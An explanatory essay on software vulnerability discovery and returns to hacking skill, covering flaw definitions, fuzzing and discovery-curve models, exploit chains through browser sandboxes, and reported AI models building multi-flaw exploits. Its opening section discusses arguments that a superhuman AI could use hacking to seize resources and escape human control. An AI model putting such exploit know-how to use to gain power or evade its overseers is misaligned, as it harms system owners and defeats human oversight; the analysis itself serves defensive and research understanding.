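# Software vulnerability discovery and the returns to skill

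## What vulnerabilities and exploits are, and what returns to skill means

Vulnerability discovery is the search for errors in software that let someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files or running commands on a stranger's machine. Software companies, academics, criminals and intelligence agencies all use much the same methods to do it, though for very different purposes, and AI systems now do a good deal of it too. It comes up in debates about AI risk because, in several well-known arguments, hacking is one of a small set of skills that lead to power more readily than most. On that view, a system only somewhat better than the best human hackers could gain far more than they can. Whether that is true depends on how people find flaws and build attacks on them, and on how quickly others fix those flaws.

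The error itself is a vulnerability, or flaw. CERT/CC is a centre that passes reports of flaws between the people who find them and the companies that must fix them. In *Vulnerability*, it defines the term broadly as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone break a security policy, written or unwritten. This includes coding mistakes, careless settings, bad design decisions and unexpected interactions between two systems. The harm can range from a leak of private data to physical injury.

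An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants. The attacker has to reach the vulnerability through the system's attack surface, which is all the parts of the system that an outsider can reach with input. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in its glossary entry *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A web browser has a large attack surface because it accepts pages, pictures, fonts and video from anyone on the internet, while a calculator program with no network connection has a very small one.

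### One flaw, from coding error to fix

A program that displays pictures might multiply the width and height stated in each file to work out how much memory to set aside. If it stores the result in a 32-bit number, which can hold nothing above 4,294,967,295, a larger result starts again from zero. A picture 65,536 dots wide and 65,537 high needs 4,295,032,832 bytes at one byte per dot, but the stored result is 65,536. The program sets aside that many bytes and begins copying in the picture, and everything after the first 65,536 bytes overwrites whatever was stored in the adjacent memory. The first error, a result too large for the number that stores it, is called an integer overflow, and the second, writing data past the end of its allotted space, is called a buffer overflow. MITRE, the research organisation behind the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, uses this pair to illustrate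 how one weakness can lead to another.

Most files that trigger such an error crash the program. An exploit is a file whose author has arranged the spilled data so that the program does something useful to the author instead. Writing an exploit is separate from finding the error, and it has become harder as system designers have added mitigations, which are built-in protections that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it.

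A flaw is a zero-day as long as the maintainers don't know about it, and no fix exists. But the term has other meanings, and CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three for "zero-day vulnerability". For some people, the flaw must become public before the maintainers learn of it. For others, it must only become public before a fix is ready, even if the maintainers have known for months. The strict sense, a flaw unknown to the maintainers, is more useful for thinking about skill, because holding such a flaw means that someone found what the maintainers had missed.

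Suppose a researcher finds the picture flaw and reports it. An authorised organisation, often the software's maker, reserves a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number for it, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The number consists of a year and a serial number. PentesterLab's *CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)* gives the example of CVE-2014-0160, which is Heartbleed, a famous flaw in a widely used encryption library. Disclosure policies commonly provide for an embargo, during which the finder keeps quiet while the maintainers write the fix. Here the fix might be two lines of code that check whether the multiplication would overflow and, if so, refuse the file. The maintainers then release the corrected code as a patch and publish the details.

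At that moment the flaw becomes an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known but still present on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. CERT/CC describes "forever day" flaws, which remain on some machines permanently because the maker has dropped the product or gone out of business, or because the owner has decided never to install the patch.

CVE numbers are the closest thing to a census of known flaws, but the totals depend on the counting rules. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the picture program has one vulnerability, not two, because the buffer overflow happens only when the integer overflow does. A way to bypass a mitigation usually gets no number, even though it may be the hardest part of an attack. Organisations also differ in how they assign numbers. According to *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), by the research group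 Epoch AI, the Linux project gained the right to issue CVE numbers in February 2024 and was soon assigning them to thousands of bug fixes carried back into older versions. This raised the count sharply without a matching increase in what anyone could break into.

### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early and influential version of the claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom says would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Hacking is included because an AI could use it to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control.

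Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. This makes the conclusion about hacking close to true by definition, since a system that can out-hack everyone else put together can presumably get past the defences they build. The definition leaves open how much better than a good human a system would have to be to meet that standard.

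Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, sets a lower bar in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gives a six-premise argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity, and the first premise concerns systems with "advanced capabilities". A system has these if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks which, when done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. His examples include hacking, scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise and includes some systems that might not be very threatening. He also notes that the link between doing a task well and gaining power can change a lot as technology changes.

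He is more guarded about hacking as a route to power than the list might suggest. He writes that even a system that is very good in absolute terms has to be judged by how it would fare against "the evolving cybersecurity defenses of its own time". A system that can beat the best individual may not be able to beat the best organisation with the best tools, which may include AI. He cites a distinction by Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers", which is roughly the difference between doing something far better than people can and being able to prevail with it against opposition.

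Bostrom's book argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans an enormous gain in power. In a review quoted in Grace's guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect, so there is no general rule that more intelligence brings correspondingly more power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a man what an elephant is to a mouse. The question is hard to settle for intelligence in general. Hacking is a better place to look because it is narrower and people can measure at least some of its results.

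### Skill, effort, speed and copies

Returns to skill are how much more a searcher achieves for a given improvement in ability, with effort held fixed. In some tasks they soon fall to zero. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, and after that even the most powerful computer can do no better than draw against that child. In Go, better play kept winning well beyond the level of the best humans. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and the following year its successor AlphaGo Zero beat that version by a hundred games to none.

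Software security has tasks of both sorts. A short, fully checked program is like noughts and crosses, because there are no flaws left for a more skilled searcher to find. A browser with millions of lines of code may be more like Go. Whether it is depends partly on the discovery curve, which shows how the number of flaws found grows with search effort. It also depends on whether a better searcher only finds the same flaws faster or finds flaws that a weaker one never would.

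Ability has no natural unit, so the claim that returns to skill are *more than proportional* requires a way to measure ability. One way is to count a searcher as twice as able as another if she needs half as many attempts to find a routine flaw. Her returns are more than proportional if she gets more than twice as much as the other searcher from the same number of attempts. The extreme case is a flaw that the weaker searcher would not find in any number of attempts.

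Effort, on this yardstick, is the total number of attempts:

attempts = attempts per hour × hours worked × number of copies

If 100 copies of a program each make 1,000 attempts an hour for ten hours, they make a million attempts in total, regardless of how good each attempt is. Fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, succeeds in its simplest form almost entirely through this kind of effort.

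Discussions of AI often conflate skill, speed and scale, since an AI system may have all three advantages at once. Carlsmith separates them, treating extra computing power as its own resource, which lets a system run more copies of itself or run faster. He also repeats Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and chips that tick about two billion times a second, a ratio of around ten million. This comparison concerns only speed. The security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted, in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), that AI would find flaws in social, economic and political systems and exploit them "at unprecedented speed, scale, and scope". Speed and scale could both grow enormously without AI becoming any more skilled at finding flaws.

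How well a defender can match an attacker's advantage depends on whether it comes from scale, skill or speed. If the attacker runs a thousand copies of a model, a defender with the same model and budget can do the same on the same code and will tend to find the same flaws. An advantage in skill is harder to offset by adding machines. Speed matters most in a race, such as when an attacker studies a new patch to exploit the flaw before system owners install it.

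### From flaws to access to power

Finding flaws, gaining access and having power over events are different achievements, and evidence for one often gets cited as evidence for another.

Far more flaws are published than are known to be used in attacks. Epoch AI's monthly counts, which go by date of publication rather than discovery, add up to about 106,000 CVE records for January to November 2026, against about 42,000 for the same months of 2025. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. That is about one in 400 of the roughly 57,000 records that Epoch AI shows for those eight months. In *making sense of the vulnpocalypse*, the security company Trend Micro cites a higher estimate, that attackers are ever seen using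 about 5% of published flaws.

The two series have nonetheless grown at similar rates. The monthly number of exploited flaws was about two thirds above its 2025 level, and the monthly number of published flaws was about four fifths above. This is weak evidence that the extra discoveries are not all harmless, because the counts come from different organisations and omit undetected attacks.

Access alone does not give an attacker power. Breaking into an office printer gains them very little, and an attacker who gets into a bank's payment system still has to move the money without being stopped. Carlsmith stresses that getting from seeking power to holding it is "non-trivial", and that it becomes harder once people notice and try to prevent it.

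A simple product helps to keep the accounts straight as far as access:

expected access = F × p × M × V

- F is the number of flaws the searcher has found that nobody else has fixed.
- p is the chance of building a working exploit for one of them.
- M is the number of reachable machines still open to it.
- V is the value of each machine to the attacker after other defences have done their work.

This is a way to organise the ideas, not a published law. It needs a small adjustment for N-days. Maintainers have already fixed these flaws in the code, but unpatched machines remain just as vulnerable. For an attacker using published flaws, F is therefore the number of those flaws, and M accounts for the effect of patching.

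The claim about skill is plausible because the number of flaws, the chance of exploiting each, and the value of the exposed machines multiply together. A searcher with four unfixed flaws, a one-in-four chance of exploiting each, and 10,000 open machines worth one unit apiece has an expected access of 10,000 units. A better searcher who doubles both the number of flaws and the chance of exploiting them gets 40,000. For small changes, the percentages roughly add. If 1% more skill brings 0.6% more flaws and a 0.7% better chance with each, access rises by about 1.3%, which is more than proportional even though neither effect is on its own. Defences change the same product, so cutting the value of each machine to a hundredth of a unit reduces the better searcher's 40,000 units to 400.

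The factors are not independent, so multiplying their averages can give a badly wrong answer. In a group of 100 servers worth 50 units each and 900 office computers worth one unit each, the average machine is worth 5.9 units. If half the machines are open to an exploit, multiplying gives 500 × 5.9, or 2,950 units. But owners tend to patch their most valuable machines first, so the 500 open machines might be 5 servers and 495 office computers. The attacker would then get 745 units, about a quarter as much.

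Other links between the factors also reduce the total. The easiest flaws to find are also the ones other people are most likely to find and fix. Using an exploit on many machines makes it more likely that someone will notice and fix the flaw. Ten separate ways into the same machine give access to only one machine, so F can grow tenfold while access barely increases. At least one link helps the attacker. An attacker can use several exploits in sequence, called an exploit chain, in which each exploit gives the access that the next one needs. A flaw that is worthless alone can therefore be useful if it completes a chain.

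## Searching large programs when one flaw is enough

An attacker's expected access depends first on how many unfixed flaws the attacker has found. For many purposes, such as getting into a particular machine, one is enough, so the machine's defenders have to worry about every flaw in its software. How much this rewards a skilled searcher depends on how much code there is to search and how quickly the rate of discovery falls as the search goes on.

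### Where flaws can hide

The Linux kernel, the program that controls everything else on a Linux machine, has tens of millions of lines of source code. Much of it operates hardware that any given machine lacks, but the rest is still far more than one person can read carefully. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists 90,705 functions, the blocks of code that make up a program, in just twelve components of the Windows kernel. A reviewer who gave each function ten minutes would need more than eight working years. Outside input can reach kernel code by several routes, including disk images, requests from ordinary programs and network traffic.

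Most products also contain code that their makers didn't write. Programmers reuse free libraries for jobs such as decoding images or encrypting traffic, so a flaw in one library appears in every product that includes the faulty version, as Heartbleed did.

Some flaws stay in the code for a long time. *Raise or Check* (Kato, Shirai et al., 2026) describes OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that was running fuzzers on 1,320 open-source projects by August 2025. In one analysis it cites of the service's records, the median time from a bug's introduction to its fix was 324 days, but maintainers typically fixed a bug within two days of its detection, so nearly all of the delay was in finding it. In another analysis it cites, the service caught most newly introduced errors within a week. The two results come from different samples, but together they suggest that fuzzing exposes some errors within a week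 and others only after months or years.

A flaw's age is a poor guide to how hard it was to find, since nobody may have looked for it before. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) points out that a defect can survive for decades without being complex, important or even exploitable.

### How people and machines search

The oldest method is to read the code. A good reader looks for assumptions the programmer made, such as that the length recorded in a file is correct, and tries to find a way to make them false. Reading can uncover logic errors that never cause a crash, such as a payment page that checks whether the user has logged in but not whether the account being charged is theirs.

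But reading is slow, and every reader has blind spots. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, studied 35 bug bounty programmes, through which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws. They found that any one researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in a given programme, but that a programme with twice as many researchers had on average about 2.1 times as many finds. They concluded that people with different skills and habits of mind find different flaws. However, the study compared different programmes, and those with more flaws to find may attract more researchers.

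Fuzzing requires much less understanding of the program. A modern fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the input. If the input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool, so over millions of rounds the search reaches deeper into the program.

Fuzzers mostly detect crashes, hangs and memory errors, and most of these are of little use to an attacker trying to break in. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, sorted 23,907 bugs from 316 projects. About 52% mainly let someone crash or stall the program, and 14% could leak the contents of memory. Only 2% were writes past the end of a buffer, like the one in the picture program, which can let an attacker run code.

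Fuzzers also have trouble with narrow conditions. If a program continues only when a 32-bit number in the file has one particular value, a random guess will succeed about once in 4.3 billion tries.

Symbolic execution, a form of program analysis, can deal with such conditions. It treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions the input must satisfy to follow a given path through the program, and uses an equation solver to find an input that meets them. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes this as a systematic way to enumerate interesting paths. The solver finds the required 32-bit number at once, but the number of paths soon becomes unmanageable. Forty yes-or-no decisions in a row allow about 1.1 trillion paths.

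Static analysis tools compare a program's code with patterns of known errors, without running the program. They can cover enormous programs, but they raise many false alarms and miss any kind of error that nobody has written a rule for. Kato and colleagues cite a survey in which 39.7% of flaws found by fuzzing received CVE numbers, compared with 13.2% of those found by static methods. The difference may reflect how serious the flaws were, or just that maintainers find a crash more convincing.

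AI agents are language models that can use all these tools. An agent typically reads some code, forms a hypothesis about a flaw, and tries to confirm it by running the program. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, analyzed 300 runs by one model. In an average run, the model formed 32 hypotheses, began checking 24 of them, and abandoned 63% of those checks, which left about nine completed. Checking a hypothesis took about 11 times as long as forming one, though this figure is approximate because another AI model classified the steps. An agent that is better at choosing what to check can therefore find more flaws from the same set of hypotheses.

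Agents often read flawed code without noticing the flaw. Zhao (2026) reports in *Where Do the Tokens Go* that they repeatedly fetch pieces of source code but struggle to connect how the program handles input with the conditions that would trigger the error. Kim and colleagues examined 110 cases where a model found a previously unknown flaw. In 77 of them, another model had inspected the same function with no more effort but did not report a flaw there.

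The methods have different blind spots, so combining them can find flaws that one of them missed. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents identify suspicious code and a fuzzer tests it. The system found 41 previously unknown flaws in 19 projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service covers, and maintainers have confirmed 26 of them.

### The chance of finding at least one flaw

Suppose a system has n components, and a searcher has the same independent chance p of finding a usable flaw in each. The chance of finding nothing in one component is 1 − p, and the chance of finding nothing in any of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one flaw is therefore:

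P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a program has 1,000 components and a searcher's chance of success on each one, p, is 0.0001, the searcher has about a 10% chance of finding a way in. That chance rises to 63% when p is 0.001 and to 99% when p is 0.005, even though a searcher with a p of 0.005 fails on any given component 99.5% of the time.

The chance of success rises steeply with p, but never more than proportionally. When p is very small, doubling it roughly doubles the chance, but the gains shrink as p grows. Raising p tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, multiplies the chance by 6.6, and raising it another fivefold, to 0.005, multiplies the chance by only 1.6. A searcher with a 99% chance has almost nothing left to gain on that target. Needing only one flaw therefore does not, by itself, make the returns to skill more than proportional.

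Returns can be more than proportional if p rises faster than the underlying ability. Finding a flaw may take several correct steps, such as noticing an odd calculation, working out which input reaches it, and seeing what goes wrong afterwards. Someone who gets each of three steps right 5% of the time has a p of 0.000125 and about a 12% chance of finding at least one flaw in 1,000 components. Doubling the ability at each step to 10% raises p to 0.001 and the chance of finding a flaw to 63%, which is more than five times as high.

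The same arithmetic explains why defenders try to expose less code. To lower the searcher's chance of success from 99% back to 10%, they could either make every component about 48 times harder to break or cut the number of components within reach from 1,000 to 21.

The formula assumes that success in one component is unrelated to success in the next, but real components share authors, libraries and testing tools. If the 1,000 components come in groups of ten, and the searcher finds a flaw in either all or none of each group, there are only 100 separate chances. With a p of 0.001, the chance of finding at least one flaw is then about 10% instead of 63%. Uneven difficulty matters much less, as long as the average p stays the same. If ten components have a p of 0.1 each and the other 990 have no flaw the searcher could find, the chance is 65%.

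### The discovery curve

The same formula describes a long search of a single program, if n is the number of random inputs tried and p is the chance that any one of them triggers a particular flaw. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, add up this chance over all the flaws in a program, each with its own p, to get the expected number found:

S(n) = sum over all flaws i of [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

The shape of this discovery curve depends on how the flaws' difficulties are distributed. If the easiest flaw turns up about once in 1,000 inputs, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on, each doubling of effort should uncover roughly one more flaw. A search that finds the tenth flaw after one day would then find the eleventh after two days, the twelfth after four, and the fifteenth after about a month.

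Böhme and Falk found that real fuzzing behaves much like this. They ran one popular fuzzer for six hours on each of 263 OSS-Fuzz programs, totaling 58.3 million lines of code, and repeated every run four times. They also used 25 test programs that each contain a known vulnerability, repeating each run 20 times, and ran a second fuzzer on six more programs for at least 90 hours each.

The effect of extra machines was simulated by dividing the time a fuzzer took on one machine by the number of machines, so a discovery made after 80 minutes counted as taking 40 minutes on two machines and 20 on four. This assumes that the machines share all information instantly and without overhead.

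On this basis, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find the same crashes that took one machine almost six hours, though this follows directly from how the study scaled its times. More informatively, each doubling of the number of machines added only about the same number of new flaws. On the 25 test programs, a straight line through the number of flaws found per doubling explained more than 97% of the variation. The number of machines needed to find each further flaw therefore grew exponentially.

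Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines have run for a month without finding anything new. In their example, Google then uses 100 times as many machines, or 2.5 million, and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines for a month to find at most five more.

This is encouraging for defenders whose opponents' only advantage is more machines. But the study could count actual vulnerabilities only in the set of 25 test programs, and all of those vulnerabilities were already known. Elsewhere it counted crashing runs or measured how much code was reached. The law also depends on flaws varying widely in how hard they are to hit, and would fail if they were all equally hard.

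*UltraFuzz* (2020) challenges it on different grounds, reporting that the speed of a search can grow faster than the number of machines if they are well coordinated. That result matters more for the speed of a search than for the computing needed to find each new flaw. If good coordination lets 64 machines do the work of 128, the searcher gains the equivalent of one doubling, but the next doubling still adds no more flaws than before.

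A better fuzzer may do more. Practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk pointed out that how hard a flaw is to find depends on the fuzzer. For example, a fuzzer that knows a programming language's grammar can produce valid programs where a simpler one produces mostly gibberish, so it can reach the same code with much less computation.

The value of a searcher's skill depends on which flaws it makes easier to find. If it makes every flaw ten times easier to find, the effect is the same as using ten times as many machines, or doubling their number a little over three times. The searcher then finds only a few more flaws, so the returns are far less than proportional. The gain can be much larger if the skill makes flaws that were practically out of reach easy to find.

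Diminishing returns within each program are also a reason to search widely. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) argues that briefly fuzzing many programs produces bugs faster than thoroughly fuzzing a few. Clark reports in *The Industrial Age of Hacking* that a breadth-first approach also made teams of people more effective. This option is open to an attacker who would be satisfied with a way into any of a hundred companies, but not to one who has to break a particular, heavily tested program.

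### Faster searchers and more creative ones

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, capture the difference between speed and skill in a simple model in which the rate of discovery falls as the search goes on:

R = C·t^(−α)

Here t is the effort spent so far, C is roughly the initial rate of discovery, and α determines how quickly that rate falls. If α is 1, the rate after ten units of effort is a tenth of what it was after one. If α is 0.5, it is still about a third. Lohn and Jackson call a searcher with a small α creative, because she keeps finding new flaws after the easy ones are gone.

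Adding up the rate from effort unit 1 to unit T gives the total number found:

S = C / (1 − α) × (T^(1 − α) − 1)

When α is exactly 1, this becomes C times the natural logarithm of T. With C set to 10, the totals are:

| α | Flaws found by 120 units | Flaws found by 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18 | 19 |
| 1 | 48 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 199 | 673 |

At an α of 1.5, ten times the effort yields about one more flaw, and the total never exceeds 20, however great the effort. At an α of 1, each doubling of effort adds the same number of flaws, about seven here, which matches the pattern in Böhme and Falk's study. At an α below 1, the total grows without limit.

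Doubling C doubles every number in the table, so the returns to a higher initial rate are proportional. Reducing α from 1.5 to 0.5 multiplies the total by 11 at 120 units of effort and by 35 at 1,200, so creativity matters more the longer the search lasts. Yet all three searchers start at the same rate, so they would score about the same on a test that counted the attempts each needed to find a routine flaw. If returns to skill in searching are more than proportional, a lower α is a likely source.

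Lohn and Jackson use the model to compare two imagined AI systems with human participants in bug bounty programmes. For the humans, they estimate a C of about 6 flaws a week and take an α of 0.4 from Maillart and colleagues. One AI system has the same α but works ten times faster. The other starts at the human rate but has an α of only 0.04.

If each week of the fast system's work counts as ten weeks of effort, these figures imply that the people would find about 97 flaws in the first year, the creative system 271 and the fast system 416. The creative system's total would catch up with the fast system's after a little over three years. Lohn and Jackson conclude that speed is more useful to a company that wants to clear out flaws before releasing its software. A more creative tool might even be counterproductive, since it could keep finding new flaws for attackers to use and defenders to fix.

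Lohn and Jackson also compare the people with a simple fuzzer, to which they give an α between 2 and 4. In their model, the fuzzer finds flaws quickly but finds few more after the first few months. This part of the comparison looks mistaken, because the figure comes from a different kind of measurement. In *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, Zhao and Liu (2016) ranked the bugs in several programs by how often each caused a crash. Their exponent describes how the chance of hitting a bug falls from one rank to the next, whereas Lohn and Jackson's α describes how the rate of discovery falls over time.

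If the chance of hitting the bug at rank i is proportional to i^(−a), a search of T attempts reaches down to about rank T^(1/a). The rate of new finds then falls as T^(1/a − 1), so α = 1 − 1/a. Values of a between 2 and 4 give an α between 0.5 and 0.75, so the fuzzer would keep finding flaws too. Its rate of finds would still fall faster than the people's, but the difference is one of degree. Böhme and Falk's more modern fuzzers have an α closer to 1.

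### What the model assumes, and whether anyone can measure α

The number of flaws found can grow without limit only if the supply of flaws is unlimited. The searcher with an α of 0.5 cannot find 673 flaws in a program that has 300. Lohn and Jackson accept that the supply is finite in real programs, and say only that people show no sign yet of reaching the limit. A searcher can also stop finding flaws while many remain. When the searcher with an α of 1.5 levels off just below 20, the program may have thousands left that this searcher would never find. The number of flaws remaining in real software also depends on how fast programmers fix old ones and add new ones.

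The human α of 0.4 is a rough figure. Maillart and colleagues fitted it to the number of weeks since each programme began, because they had no record of how long anyone spent searching. They found that researchers tend to leave for newly launched programmes, so part of the decline probably comes from fewer people looking, and the decline per hour of work could be slower. But newcomers who think differently also join, and companies keep changing their software, which gives researchers new flaws to find. The 0.4 therefore reflects changes in both the researchers and the software. Some programmes did not follow the pattern at all, including Twitter's, where the rate of discovery stayed almost constant.

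A curve that fits past discoveries well may not predict future ones. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that extending a discovery curve is unjustified without knowing its true equation, because the forecast depends on the equation chosen. Ding and Le Goues found that discoveries often come in bursts separated by long slow periods, rather than along a smooth curve.

For a single fuzzer on a single program, better estimates are available. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed methods that ecologists use to work out how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. In software, a "species" can be a crash, or a path that an input takes through the program. The rarest species seen so far are the best guide to those still unseen. A formula called the Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next input will reveal something new:

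chance of a new species ≈ number of species seen exactly once / number of inputs tried

Böhme tried this while fuzzing a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

Another formula, Chao1, estimates how many species are still missing by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them seen twice, and the formula gives about 1,430 missing paths, for a total of roughly 6,370. At 24 hours the estimated total was only about 5,200. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore about 18% too high and the 24-hour estimate about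 4% too low, which is good for such a simple method.

When judging security from these numbers, even a small chance per input can matter because it adds up over a whole search. A chance of 0.8 in a million, repeated over a million inputs, gives about a 55% chance of finding at least one new path, though that path need not contain a flaw. The estimates also cover only what that fuzzer could reach from its starting files. A comparison of skill would require information about the flaws that a different kind of searcher would find.

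A fair comparison would have several searchers work on the same unchanging software and record each one's effort. Kim and colleagues came close to this by giving AI models the same limit on how much text they could produce while searching the same twelve Windows components. In three successive equal stretches of work, one model found 18, 6 and 1 new flaws, while another found 51, 22 and 43. Three points are too few to fit an exponent reliably, and the second model's count nearly doubled in the final stretch, which does not fit a steadily falling curve.

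## Turning flaws into full control of a machine

An attacker who has found a flaw still needs a working exploit. For a browser or a phone, the chance of building one (the factor p in expected access) is often low. The designers assume that some of their code contains errors and put barriers around it, so an attacker who exploits one error usually gains very little.

### Why one flaw is seldom enough

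A typical memory error lets an attacker do one forbidden thing, such as read some of the system's memory or overwrite it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that neither ability is very useful alone on a system with all its defences switched on. One such defence, address randomisation, puts the operating system's code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can only overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. A second flaw that lets the attacker read memory can reveal where things are, and the two flaws together can give full control of the machine.

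Many flaws are never turned into full control of a machine. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old error that makes FFmpeg, a widely used video library, write a few bytes outside their allotted space, but Carlini and colleagues think the error would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found errors in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them.

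The number of flaws an attacker needs depends on which barriers are in the way, and sometimes one is enough. The same model took over a server running the FreeBSD operating system, without an account on it, by exploiting a single 17-year-old error in its file-sharing service. The mitigations that normally stop such an attack did not cover that piece of code.

### The stages of an attack on a browser or phone

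When someone opens a web page, the browser runs the programs that the page contains. The author of a malicious page can therefore run code, but the browser tightly restricts what that code can do. To escape these restrictions, the attacker uses a flaw in the part of the browser that runs the programs, or in a part that decodes pictures or video, to corrupt the browser's memory. The attacker then has to turn the corruption into a reliable ability to read and write memory, which exploit writers call a primitive.

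To get past the mitigations, the attacker next has to find out where things are in memory and get around protections against running unauthorised code. Doing so gives the attacker control of the process that displays the page, but browsers run that process in a sandbox, which denies it access to the user's files and most of the machine. Escaping the sandbox usually takes another flaw, in a more privileged program that the process can communicate with. Even then, the attacker has only the user's rights. Gaining control of the rest of the machine takes local privilege escalation, often through a flaw in the kernel.

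Attacks on phones go through similar stages. The most valuable are "zero-click" attacks, which start with something the phone processes automatically, such as an incoming message, and require no action from the owner.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. The exploit used a heap spray, which fills memory with many copies of chosen data so that an imprecise write is likely to hit something useful. Anthropic withheld the details because the software's makers had not yet fixed the flaws.

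It is not entirely clear how much of this the model did alone. For several browsers, it found ways to read and write memory and combined them without human help. Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. In one case they added a sandbox escape and a local privilege escalation, so that an attacker could write directly to the kernel when a user opened a web page. Carlini and colleagues do not say whether this was the four-flaw chain. They also report nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account.

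A later chain shows more clearly what each flaw contributes. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), another Anthropic model used four flaws in Google's Chrome browser:

- One corrupted memory in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a page's programs.
- One escaped a smaller sandbox around V8 and took control of the process that displays the page.
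- One leaked the memory layout of Chrome's more privileged main process.
- One ran code outside the browser's sandbox altogether.

The chain needed two flaws just to get control of the page's process, and it included no local privilege escalation. The number of flaws in a chain can therefore differ from the number of stages. Google has fixed all four flaws.

### How a chain magnifies skill

Suppose an attack has k stages and the attacker has the same independent chance s of succeeding at each. The chance of completing the whole chain is:

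P = s^k

An attacker who succeeds at each stage of a four-stage chain half the time completes the chain about 6% of the time. If the success rate at each stage rises to 80%, the attacker completes it 41% of the time. Being 1.6 times as good at each stage therefore makes the attacker 6.6 times as likely to complete the chain.

The effect is smaller when s is already high. Raising s from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the chance of completing the chain from 81% to 96%, a factor of only 1.2. But the chance of failure falls from 19% to 4%, which matters to an attacker who expects a failed attempt to alert the victim.

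The formula assumes that all stages are equally hard, that success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next, and that the attacker gets a single attempt. These assumptions often don't hold in real attacks.

### Unequal and related stages

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far nine AI models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8. For each flaw, each model received the code that fixed it and had three runs of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. The stages here are steps in exploiting a single flaw, but the same formula should apply. The table shows the number of flaws on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, reached each stage in at least one run.

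| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 |
| Built a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 |
| Built a primitive or leaked the memory layout outside it | 21 | 2 |
| Took control of what the program does next | 18 | 1 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 |

Mythos Preview triggered 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5, but it took control of the program on 18 times as many. The gap widens from stage to stage, as the formula predicts, but a steady advantage of 1.4 times at each of the four stages would have produced a final gap of only about 3.5 times. The biggest difference came at V8's sandbox. Mythos Preview got past it on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had built a primitive inside it, while GPT-5.5 did so on 2 of 13.

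Getting past a single hard stage can therefore matter more than a small advantage at every stage. An attacker who has the other necessary skills but cannot escape the sandbox gains far more from learning to escape than from getting better at triggering flaws.

Success at one stage also tends to accompany success at the others, since some flaws are easier to exploit from start to finish. On the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it typically did so in two runs out of three. If all 41 flaws had been equally hard, succeeding on 18 of them would imply a chance of about 17.5% per run, and the model would have succeeded only once on about four fifths of those 18.

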